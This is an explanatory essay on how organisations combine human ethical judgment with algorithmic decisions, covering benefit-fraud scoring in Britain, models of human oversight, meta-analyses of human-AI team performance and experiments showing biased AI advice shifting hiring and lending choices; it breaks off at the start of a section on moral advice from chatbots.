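# Combining human ethical judgment with machine decisions: what organisations and governments need to change

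## What does it mean to combine human ethical judgment with machine decisions?

Hospitals, employers, banks, armies and public agencies use software to recommend or make decisions about people, and they often keep a person in the process to supply ethical judgment. Ethical judgment means deciding what should be done when values conflict or when a rule fits a case badly. It differs from prediction, which machines do quickly and in bulk.

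Some British councils combine human ethical judgment with machine decisions when they handle benefits claims. An officer who opens a claim sees a score for the risk of fraud. According to Big Brother Watch, a British civil-liberties group, the score determines how much proof the claimant must produce. Officials may ask only for copies of documents if the score is low. With a higher score, they demand originals and may follow up with calls or a home visit.

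The human-machine interface is everything through which a person and a machine exchange information and control, including the score, the notes field and the button that releases the money. The council's software is a decision support system because it gives a score or recommendation and leaves the formal decision to a person. The organisation that develops the software is the provider, and the council that uses it is the deployer. An officer overrides the software by departing from its output, for example by paying a claim that it marked as suspect.

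Officers can misuse a score through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, or through algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgment. Deployers want officers to have calibrated trust, which means relying on the system as much as its performance in the case at hand warrants.

### Prediction and ethical judgment

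The score indicates how likely the claim is to be false. The officer must decide whether it is right to stop payment on this evidence. Van Rooy (2024), in *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance*, argues more generally that machine learning has improved statistical prediction, but prediction is only one part of a decision.

Even when a score is accurate, someone must still judge how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose the score is an accurate probability of fraud, *p*, and only two kinds of mistake matter: refusing an honest claimant, which does harm *H*, and paying a fraudulent one, which does harm *F*. Refusal does less expected harm than payment only when *p* × *F* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, or equivalently when *p* is above *H* / (*H* + *F*). An official who thinks it nine times worse to leave an honest family without money than to pay a cheat should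 refuse only when *p* is above 90%. One who thinks the mistakes equally bad should refuse when it is above 50%. Both can accept the same score, and they cannot settle which ratio is right by collecting more fraud data.

In real cases, the categories themselves may not fit. A claimant who has changed bank accounts twice in a month may look like a fraudster but be leaving a violent partner. Koutsikouri, Hylving and colleagues (2023), in *Seven Elements of Phronesis*, use phronesis, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, to mean the ability to see what a particular situation calls for, and contrast it with calculation. A person with judgment asks whether the categories are right and what everyone might be missing. A good emergency nurse, for example, works through the standard assessment but stays alert to the chance that a routine injury hides something serious.

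Koutsikouri and colleagues think most of this ability cannot pass to machines, because automated decision systems need known data and preset goals. That describes a fraud classifier well but is less convincing for the general-purpose language models of 2026, which can discuss a case's unusual circumstances at length. The argument for human judgment therefore cannot rest only on what machines are unable to do. *Responsible (use of) AI*, by Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues (2023) from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, places responsibility for ethical behaviour on the human-machine system as a whole. It also relies on AI's weak grasp of context, but it warns that talk of "ethical AI" leads people to expect guaranteed good conduct from a machine, a concern that applies to better machines as well.

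Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) keeps prediction and judgment further apart than the councils do. Its model scores new claimants' requests for an advance on their first regular payment of Universal Credit, a state benefit. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the tool from December 2025, the model outputs a probability of fraud, and high-risk requests go to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. The employee never sees the probability. DWP also mixes in requests from a control group and does not tell staff that a referral came from the model.

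Hiding a model's score from an officer prevents the officer from deferring to it, which removes the most direct cause of automation bias. But it also weakens contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to learn of a decision, challenge it and have it corrected. Claimants can appeal a refusal in the ordinary way, but the officer who refused them cannot tell them that a model selected them.

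### Four ways to share a decision

Engineers usually sort such systems by how much the machine does on its own. Van Rooy uses a five-level scale from Simmler and Frischknecht: the machine offers options, acts once a person approves, acts unless a person vetoes, acts and then informs someone, or acts with no human involvement. For ethical judgment, the point at which a person can consider what ought to happen matters more, and sorting by it gives four arrangements.

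The machine may advise while a person decides, as with the council officer or a doctor who reads a scan alongside an AI's findings. The person exercises ethical judgment in every case and can choose something the software never proposed, such as paying now and checking later. How much time they have for that judgment depends on staffing. Requests that the DWP model referred and an employee then approved had a median delay one day longer than requests approved automatically, and presumably much of that day was spent waiting. Broader checks require many staff. According to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, around 6,000 staff were reviewing existing Universal Credit claims by March 2025, and the programme had covered 1.15 million of them.

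A person may also approve each output. The machine selects one action but does not carry it out until someone consents. Approvers and advised officers are both "in the loop", which means that no decision takes effect until a person acts on it. But the approver decides only whether the proposed action may go ahead, rather than what should happen to the claimant. The approver can in principle take as long as the case needs, but in practice other cases are waiting. Koutsikouri and colleagues also point to organisations that have staff rubber-stamp automated decisions to escape the rules for fully automated ones.

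In human oversight, a person is "on the loop": the machine acts by default, while the person monitors its decisions and can intervene. Any decision that nobody stops goes through, so human ethical judgment enters only when the supervisor notices a problem. The supervisor has until the veto window closes to make that judgment. If the machine reports only after acting, as when a security system locks a building and then notifies the guards, the supervisor can at best undo the effect.

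Some decisions must be made too quickly to ask a person first. In 2014 the US Air Force fitted F-16 jets with a system that detects when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, takes control from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Lyons and colleagues credit it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft by 2023. People decided beforehand when the system may take over, and it applies their decision. An agency does something similar when it sets the score above which a claim goes to an officer. It may also use preference elicitation, which means learning people's priorities from their choices or stated reasons so that a machine can apply them. Under this arrangement, many people can contribute to the ethical judgment and take months over it, but none of them considers the particular claimant.

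DWP's model also contains judgments made before any case is seen, and the department reviews them. Its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, although employees then rejected referred requests from both groups at an equivalent rate. For some age groups, referrals were more frequent and less often correct. The department still judged it "reasonable and proportionate" to keep using the model because a person reviews every referral, delays are short, and the model is about three times as effective at finding fraud risk as random selection. It also committed to retraining the model. Deciding how much unevenness in referrals to accept for a given reduction in fraud is an ethical question. The officers who handle referrals could not have answered it, because the pattern isn't visible in any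 single file.

### Gates and switches

The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" are spatial metaphors that people use loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish them by a causal test instead. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. They call this involvement constitutive and compare it to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, modify or override them from outside. This involvement is corrective and works like a switch. By this test, the advised officer and the approver are in the loop, while the supervisor and the people who set values in advance are on the loop.

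If the person does nothing, a decision that needs their approval is blocked, but one they only supervise goes ahead. Baum and Laux argue that moving from approval to supervision changes the kind of causal role the person has. An influential scale of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens puts "acts if the human approves" right next to "allows the human a limited time to veto", as if moving between them were one more small step towards machine authority.

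People can correct a machine's decisions at different times. A supervisor at a dashboard can stop a decision before it takes effect, and so can a reviewer hours later if the office holds each day's decisions for review before releasing them. A weekly audit comes too late for last week's claimants but can change how the system treats the next ones. People can also make corrections in advance, for example by adjusting the distance at which a car brakes by itself, because the braking happens too fast for any driver to interrupt. Baum and Laux count such settings as human involvement, and not just ordinary design, only if people can revise them based on how the system behaves.

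Whether a person is a gate also depends on which decision is meant. In Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, a DWP spokesperson said that the tool "does not replace human judgement". This is true of requests that the model refers to an employee, who has to approve or decline them. But DWP writes in its public record both that there is "no automated decision making" and that some requests are "approved automatically". These two statements are consistent only if an automatic approval does not count as a decision.

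The same ambiguity affects newer uses. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a written answer from October, the department said it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. In November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported a trial of a model that helps pick claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Staff may well have to approve any cut in benefit. But being picked for review is itself a burden, as it was for the council claimants who had home visits, and nobody approves that step if the model's choice goes through by default.

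Baum and Laux call someone an overseer only if they have the preparation and the position to monitor consciously and to intervene so that risks fall substantially. A clerk who clicks "approve" all day without looking does not qualify. They also hold that oversight is corrective by nature, so a person who must act for the process to run is, in that role, part of what needs overseeing. This is partly true by definition, and they accept that one employee may both run the process and oversee it. The practical worry is that people who run a process lack distance from it, so Baum and Laux propose a second, independent layer of oversight that looks at patterns across many cases.

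Knowing where a person sits in the decision process also doesn't establish how far the judgment is their own. A judge who reads a reoffending score can still reason from the file and the hearing, and could have reached the same view without the score, whereas a surgeon who sees the edges of a tumour through an augmented-reality overlay could not have done so without the overlay. Baum and Laux's most awkward case is an intensive-care clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has been shaped by long use of an alert system. Such a clinician may override an alert while still applying criteria learned from the system. How often this happens is an empirical question that their taxonomy does not settle.

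### What the person is there to do

The American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) write in *Humans in the Loop* that policymakers who insist on human involvement rarely specify what the person is there to do. They distinguish nine roles, which can overlap. They use "in the loop" more broadly than Baum and Laux, for anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision.

The most familiar way to combine the two is for a person to correct the machine's mistakes. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that could accuse people of fraud and penalise them with no person involved. It flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check, charged those who did not reply, and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit later found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed.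 The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the comparison doesn't show how much review helped, and reviewers who let through that many false accusations are a poor safeguard.

Crootof and colleagues describe several ways a person can correct a machine's decision. Catching a factual error requires care more than ethical judgment, but the other kinds of correction do require ethical judgment. For example, if a patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood transfusions, a physician may need to adjust a risk estimate that assumes them. A reviewer may also reject an output that is statistically accurate but reproduces a bias that society does not accept.

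People serve other purposes as well. They can act as a backstop when the machine breaks down, like a pilot who takes over from a failing autopilot. They can give reasons, so that someone an agency turns down knows what to contest. Some hold that letting a machine alone make a serious decision about a person is an affront to dignity, however accurate the decision, and that having a human decide shows respect. A person may also be there to answer for the result. This is meant to prevent a responsibility gap, in which no one seems to have had enough knowledge or control to be fairly blamed for a harm. Crootof and colleagues think that blaming the person can be legitimate if they had the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision, but that otherwise they are only a scapegoat for the organisation.

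Three of the roles require little or no ethical judgment. A human can link the system to its users, keep a job that automation would have removed, or be there only to show that somebody did something about the risks. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are there for that last reason. Accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether a human reviewer is worth having, because it does not measure whether the reviewer gives refused claimants a hearing.

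The remaining human role is to add friction. A rule that a person must approve each trade, for example, would deliberately slow high-frequency trading. In other settings, deployers buy machines for their speed. *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps*, Speculative Friction's interview with the law professor Brett Frischmann, describes how the push for speed and seamlessness leaves people less able to pause and reflect. Van Rooy draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast thinking, which is instinctive and relies on rules of thumb, and slow thinking, which weighs options and consequences. On this account, an interface should prompt slow thinking when a decision needs it. Koutsikouri and colleagues would add that skilled people often judge without conscious reflection, so a minute may be enough for an expert to judge a familiar kind of case.

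Delay can also harm people. Advances exist for people who cannot cover their bills until the first payment, and an honest claimant whom the model refers typically waits a day longer for the money. In an F-16 close to the ground, a pause for reflection would kill the pilot. Human deliberation therefore has to be rationed, and in the DWP system the model's scores largely determine where it goes, because employees spend most of their time on high-scoring requests. Whether that is a good use of their time depends on whether a person and a machine together decide better than either would alone.

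## Does a person working with a machine decide better than either alone?

In experiments, people working with a machine decide better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two is better alone. Adding a human reviewer to a machine that outperforms the reviewer therefore tends to make decisions worse. These experiments measure things like accuracy, speed and quality, not whether the person makes a decision more ethical.

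### Dividing work by strengths

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, writing about air traffic control, listed what people and machines each do better. They thought people were better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, generalising from examples and exercising judgment. Machines were better at fast and precise responses, repetitive work, calculation and doing many things at once. Engineers call dividing tasks between people and machines "function allocation". Computers now store and retrieve far more than any person can remember, so part of the list is out of date, but organisations still count on people for judgment.

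*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that having different strengths is not enough to make people and AI decide better together. One reason is that most decision systems don't really divide the work. The software produces a verdict on the whole case, the person reaches their own, and the person then chooses between them. To choose well, the person must know when to trust the machine, a separate skill that isn't covered by Fitts's list of what people and machines each do better.

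The machine that performs best alone may also not be the best one for a person to work with. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) model a person who either acts or hands the decision to a machine without reviewing its choice. They give the example of an AI agent that books flights, which users might never let book business trips because those depend on company rules and itineraries. Its designer should then train it for personal trips, even if that makes it worse at booking business ones. Greenwood and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how much better a person can do with a machine designed for the cases it will receive than with the machine that performs best alone. By the same logic, a council whose officers always decide hardship cases themselves should choose software for how well it handles the other cases.

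### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. On average, people with AI beat people alone by 0.64, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. These figures are Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

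The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI did, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time on both. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and reached 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. People alone classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy and reached 90% with the AI. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine. This hypothesis fits how the systems work, since a person made the final decision in more than 95% of them.

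When the AI was stronger, people working with it did worse than the AI alone, but they still beat people alone by 0.74. A better model can improve a team's decisions even as the team falls further behind what the model could achieve by itself. It therefore doesn't follow from these results that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, as Wilson and colleagues infer.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers as of 26 October 2026. AI agents find and read the studies, extract the numbers and update the analysis as new papers appear. People working with generative AI did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.53, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. Only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone, and the shortfall shrinks to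 0.20 without eight outliers. The researchers checked the agents' work on small samples, and because they include only peer-reviewed papers, the evidence lags behind the newest models. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies and found the same pattern, so it probably isn't limited to older systems.

In the 2026 analysis, combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, which is closer to what Fitts had in mind. This is a correlation, and experiments that split the work may also differ in other ways. Such experiments used to be very rare. Only three of the 106 in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance.

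An average also hides exceptions. In *LungDiag*, a study of an AI system for diagnosing respiratory disease, nine physicians worked through 110 patient records. The measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false diagnoses. Physicians using the AI scored 0.834, higher than the AI alone (0.745), even though the best physician alone scored only 0.541.

In a more recent study, a machine diagnosed cases far more accurately than physicians did. Microsoft published this test of its system MAI-DxO in *Science* in October 2026. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system simulates a panel of clinical experts who choose questions and tests, then revise their hypotheses as results arrive. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, as EconoTimes'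 *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports. Physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The figures for physicians with references address one criticism of an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025). *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) objected that the earlier version had denied physicians the textbooks and colleagues they normally rely on, and that 21 generalists were too few for broad conclusions. Textbooks and online references helped physicians a good deal, but closed only a small part of the gap.

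Microsoft compared its system with physicians who worked individually, not with teams of specialists, so the scores don't show how well a physician would do with the system's help. The cases were simulations, so the scores also don't show what would happen to patients. Each case had a correct answer, so the test didn't cover questions such as whether a frail patient should undergo a painful treatment.

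### When review reduces errors

It is possible to work out when a human reviewer makes a machine's decisions more accurate. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *h* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. In *N* cases, the machine makes *N* × *e* errors. The reviewer removes *N* × *e* × *h* of them, but adds *N* × (1 − *e*) × *f* new ones. Review therefore reduces errors only if

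*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

In an invented example, a machine decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 500 (5%) of them wrong. Human reviewers correct 40% of the errors, which removes 200, but they also overturn 3% of the 9,500 correct decisions, which adds 285. The total rises from 500 errors to 585. To avoid adding errors overall, the reviewers would have to overturn no more than about 2.1% of the correct decisions. Even a low rate of mistaken overturns can outweigh the corrections, because the machine is right 19 times as often as it is wrong.

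As the machine improves, reviewers can overturn a smaller share of its correct decisions before they do more harm than good. If its error rate falls to 1% and the reviewers stay the same, they fix 40 errors and create 297, and the break-even point drops to about 0.4% of correct decisions. With an error rate of 20%, the break-even point is 10%. This is a reason to send people the cases where the machine is most likely to be wrong, if someone can identify those cases. Some machines are so bad that almost any review helps. Michigan's MIDAS system was wrong in 93% of the fraud accusations it made without human review. Reviewers who caught 40% of those errors would have reduced the total number of errors even if they had also overturned every correct accusation.

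The same arithmetic applies to the hotel and bird results. The machine alone was wrong 27% of the time in both tasks. When people made the final choice, the error rate for hotel reviews rose to 31%, so they changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. For birds, the error rate fell to 10%, so people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 machine errors, or 63%.

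In Microsoft's hard cases, a physician who corrected 40% of the system's errors could reject only about 8% of its correct diagnoses before review lowered accuracy. That is difficult for someone who misses the diagnosis 64% of the time when working alone. Correcting an error is also harder here than in a decision to pay or refuse, because a physician who rightly rejects the system's diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one.

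### When some errors are worse than others

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. Suppose the machine's 500 errors are 300 honest claimants refused and 200 fraudulent claimants paid. The table compares two groups of officers. Both catch 40% of the machine's errors and overturn 3% of its correct decisions, but the lenient officers mostly change refusals into payments and the suspicious officers mostly do the reverse. In the last row, each wrongful refusal counts as much as nine wrongful payments.

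| | Machine alone | With lenient officers | With suspicious officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants refused | 300 | 185 | 500 |
| Fraudulent claimants paid | 200 | 400 | 85 |
| Total errors | 500 | 585 | 585 |
| Total harm | 2,900 | 2,065 | 4,585 |

Lenient officers make the decisions less accurate but reduce the harm by 29%. They are worth having for anyone who thinks refusing an honest claimant is more than about 1.7 times as bad as paying a cheat. Suspicious officers increase the harm by 58%, yet they are exactly as accurate as lenient ones, so an agency that knows only its officers' accuracy can't tell which kind it has.

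Leniency alone is a weak argument for human review, though. The council could also reduce wrongful refusals by changing one setting, so that the software refuses a claim only at a higher probability of fraud. That change would apply to every claimant equally. A fair test would compare the officers with software whose threshold already reflects the right moral weights. To do better than that software, the officers need to know something the score leaves out, for example that the claimant with two new bank accounts is leaving a violent partner.

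### Why always keeping a human can make decisions worse

*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which an agency sees a machine's prediction and then either acts on it or passes the case to an official. The trade-off is that the official has extra information but may have different priorities.

Suppose the agency weighs both kinds of mistake equally, while the officer counts a wrongful refusal as nine times worse. The agency would then refuse a claim when the probability of fraud is above 50%, and the officer only when it is above 90%. They disagree about every claim in between, which Xu calls the disagreement interval. Xu proves that the agency gains from passing a case to the officer only if the officer's information could move the probability either below the interval or above it.

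For example, the machine may put the probability of fraud at 60%. If the agency acts on this prediction, it will refuse the claim and have a 40% chance of being wrong. If a phone call to the claimant would move the officer's estimate to either 20% or 95%, the officer would pay in the first case and refuse in the second. The agency would agree with both decisions, and the chance of a mistake would fall to 12%. But if the call could move the estimate only to 40% or 80%, the officer would pay in either case. The chance of a mistake would then be 60%, so the agency would do better to act on the machine's prediction.

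Xu shows that cases like this exist whenever the agency and the official have different cutoffs and the official's information can never settle the matter completely. A rule that a human must always decide will then make some decisions worse. Giving the official more information doesn't necessarily help. If the machine puts the probability at 92%, a poorly informed official refuses, as the agency would. A somewhat better informed one may lower the estimate to 85% and pay, which the agency considers a mistake. A more accurate algorithm can also make decisions worse, and in some cases the agency would do better to provide none than the most accurate one available.

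The remedy in the model is to decide case by case who should have the final say. Xu describes a similar approach to reports of child maltreatment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. If a report's risk score is above a threshold, the system automatically accepts the report for follow-up. Otherwise, a social worker sees the score and other information and decides.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Xu treats this as a rule that the agency must always pass the decision to a person, which is too strong, since an overseer can also be "on the loop", monitoring the system and stepping in when needed. Xu's model also assumes that officials combine the machine's prediction with their own information perfectly, which real people don't.

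The more important limit is that "worse" in this model means worse by the agency's priorities. If wrongly refusing an honest family really is nine times as bad as paying a cheat, the officer is right about every claim on which the two disagree. By departing from the agency's wishes, the officer then supplies the ethical judgment that human review is supposed to provide. So the proof counts against always keeping a human involved only to the extent that the agency's priorities are better than the officer's.

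### Do people supply better ethics?

The averages above don't show whether people's priorities are better than the machine's. Vaccaro and colleagues limit their 2024 conclusion to the kinds of performance researchers chose to measure, and they accept that helping people decide is a sensible goal where full automation would be unethical or where the AI doesn't share human values. The case for human judgment is strongest when a rule fits a person badly, as with the patient who refuses blood transfusions. But the suspicious officers in the table were also using human judgment. People can add prejudice to a decision as easily as mercy, and experiments on discrimination test how often they add prejudice.

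Another argument is that governments may be obliged to consult AI, because officials owe the public the best decisions they can make with reasonable effort. The political philosopher Jason Brennan holds that it is presumptively unjust to take away people's liberty or property, or seriously harm their prospects, through incompetent decisions. Trying hard isn't enough to meet this duty if a better method is available. Human judgment has well-known flaws, and when the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested political experts' forecasts, he found no area in which they clearly beat even crude statistical extrapolation. On this view, if engineers build a system that is both accurate and ethically sound, officials who ignore it are failing the people they govern.

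Under this argument, officials must take the system's advice seriously and use it to examine their own views, but they don't have to obey it. This duty exists only if the system is ethically sound, which a government can't establish by measuring accuracy. Somebody must decide which harms count and how much, and the people who would have to agree on this are the ones whose judgment is unreliable, according to the argument. Tetlock's result doesn't settle the question either, because it concerns prediction and not ethical judgment.

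Still, the experiments support requiring officials to consult a machine more than they support requiring a person to review its every decision. A duty to consult makes sense if officials decide better with the machine than without it, and on average people do. Mandatory review is harder to defend on grounds of accuracy, because a reviewer who is weaker than the machine usually makes its results worse. Its defenders have to show that reviewers notice morally important facts the machine misses, or weigh such facts better, often enough to make up for the good decisions they spoil. Reviewers can do this only if they keep judging for themselves after seeing the machine's answer.

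## Do people keep using their ethical judgment when a machine is involved?

People often use less of their ethical judgment when a machine is involved. Some defer to the machine and let its output settle a question they should have considered themselves, as when a council officer refuses every claim with a high fraud score. Others distance themselves from a wrong by having a machine do what they would be ashamed to do in person, as when a manager sets the software to minimise payments and doesn't ask how it will do so.

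### Why it is hard to watch a reliable machine

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a basic problem with human monitoring. Engineers automate a task because a machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to watch for the machine's mistakes. The operator can't repeat the machine's calculations fast enough to check them, so can judge only whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgment wasn't good enough for the task, it is a poor test of the results. Bainbridge also cited vigilance studies that found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it.

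When a machine keeps giving correct outputs, people come to trust it and check it less carefully. Psychologists call this complacency. It is closely related to automation bias, which can lead people to ignore what they see for themselves. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey suggests that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that training does little to prevent it. It tends to be worse when people have other work to do, because they attend to that instead of the machine. People watch a machine more closely when it fails often.

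Some complacency is a sensible use of time. Suppose a full check of a benefit claim takes ten minutes and always catches any mistake. If the software gets 20% of claims wrong, an officer finds one error for every five checks, or 50 minutes of work. At an error rate of 5%, finding one error takes more than three hours, and at 1% it takes nearly 17 hours. An officer with a queue of other cases will be tempted to spend that time on them instead. But an error does the same harm to the family it affects, however rare errors are.

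One way to avoid complacency is to automate only what a machine does almost perfectly, such as changing gears in a car, so that nobody needs to supervise it. This works less well for ethical judgment. Engineers can count how often a gearbox fails, but people who disagree about how bad it is to refuse an honest claimant will also disagree about which refusals are failures. The officer may also miss an ethical mistake because nothing on the screen shows that a suspicious-looking claimant is leaving a violent partner.

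People may also defer before they have formed a view of their own. In *Automating Inequality*, Virginia Eubanks describes child-welfare workers in Allegheny County who were tempted to change their own risk estimates to match the model's. If workers do this, the agency will think it has two independent opinions when it has only one.

### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct a machine that discriminates. Its experiment involved 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

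The researchers first recruited more than 500 members of the public to act as applicants. As a stand-in for a job, the applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. As a stand-in for a loan, they received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to give back to the lender. The researchers then trained AI models on the results to predict which applicants would do well. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, among other characteristics, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI left out gender and nationality.

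Each professional saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. They knew the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Of the professionals, 460 chose without AI, 474 had recommendations from the fair AI, and 477 had them from the generic AI. The AI gave each applicant an overall grade and showed how each characteristic had affected it. The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Professionals earned more if the applicants they chose performed better.

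Participants followed the AI's advice surprisingly little. Even when the AI graded one applicant far above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the experiment, found that bankers with the generic AI chose applicants who repaid 110 units on average, about the same as bankers without AI. The applicants the AI recommended repaid 120. The 120 figure probably overstates how good the advice was, because the researchers didn't test their models on a separate set of applicants.

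Even so, the AI changed who got chosen. Professionals without AI favoured women over men. This bias disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the generic AI, although the full report's breakdown by gender shows this reversal among male professionals. The generic AI also made professionals less likely to choose Italians. This effect was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians without AI. The fair AI did not change German professionals' bias against Italians.

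People could mostly ignore the generic AI's advice and still absorb its bias, because when advice leans in one direction, even a slight influence on each choice can change the overall result. The professionals also kept their own biases. Those who had said beforehand that they preferred women or Italians were more likely to choose them, and this effect was about as strong with AI as without it.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. For oversight to prevent discrimination, people must reject the discriminatory part of the advice and keep the rest, but these professionals resisted fair and discriminatory advice about equally. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination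 and may perpetuate it.

The professionals also had little insight into their own behaviour. Those who reported relying on the AI were no more likely than the others to have followed its recommendations. Users of the generic AI rated its fairness as highly as users of the fair AI rated theirs, even though the researchers had told them about the difference. An employer therefore can't find out how much its staff defer to a machine just by asking them.

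Afterwards, the researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, the interviewees put the company first. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it was part of the company's strategy. One asked whose perspective they were supposed to take, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." This attitude differs from complacency, because people who hold it may notice that a recommendation is unfair and still not think it is their job to correct it. Interviews with 13 volunteers can't show how common the attitude is. Interviewees also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

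### Screening résumés with a biased adviser

In another experiment, people followed a biased machine much more closely. For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people in the United States to screen résumés for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview. Two qualified candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The researchers had checked that these four résumés were of similar quality. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, so participants who paid attention had to choose either two white candidates and one non-white candidate or the reverse.

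Participants did this once without AI and three times with simulated AI recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how real language models ranked résumés. Some participants saw bias that matched common American stereotypes, such as a preference for white candidates in high-status jobs, while others saw bias in the opposite direction.

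Participants showed no significant preference for either group when they had no AI or when its recommendations were neutral, but their choices followed the AI's when its recommendations were biased. For high-status jobs, participants favoured white candidates 75% of the time when a moderately biased AI favoured them 74% of the time. Participants favoured either group about 90% of the time when the AI always favoured that group for these jobs.

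Because the four qualified candidates were about equally good, participants could follow the AI's recommendation without choosing a much worse candidate. No single choice was clearly wrong, and the discrimination was visible only in the pattern of choices. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would reject a much better candidate because an AI recommended someone else. But real employers also have to choose between similarly qualified candidates, and a biased recommendation could then determine whom they choose.

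Some participants did resist. Among those who said the recommendations had not been important to them, severe bias that matched stereotypes changed choices by only 4% on average, compared with choosing without AI. Equally severe bias that went against stereotypes changed them by 49%. These participants may have recognised the bias only when it matched a familiar prejudice. This analysis was exploratory, however, and participants rated the recommendations only after using them. Some may have called the recommendations unimportant because they had already rejected them.

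Thinking about prejudice beforehand may also help. Participants who took an implicit association test before screening résumés, rather than afterwards, selected candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for a job up to 13% more often. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. But the comparisons between individual groups were not statistically significant, and a participant's test score did not predict their choices.

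The two experiments differ in how closely people followed the AI, perhaps because the situations were different. The Commission's participants were professionals who knew whether their AI was fair and saw a short list of characteristics. The American participants came from a general online panel, had little time and saw candidates of similar quality. In both experiments, biased advice still changed who got chosen, even though people made the final decision.

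### Taking moral advice from a chatbot

A hiring grade affects an ethical decision indirectly. People can also get direct advice from language models about what is right or wrong, and in several experiments this advice changed their judgments.

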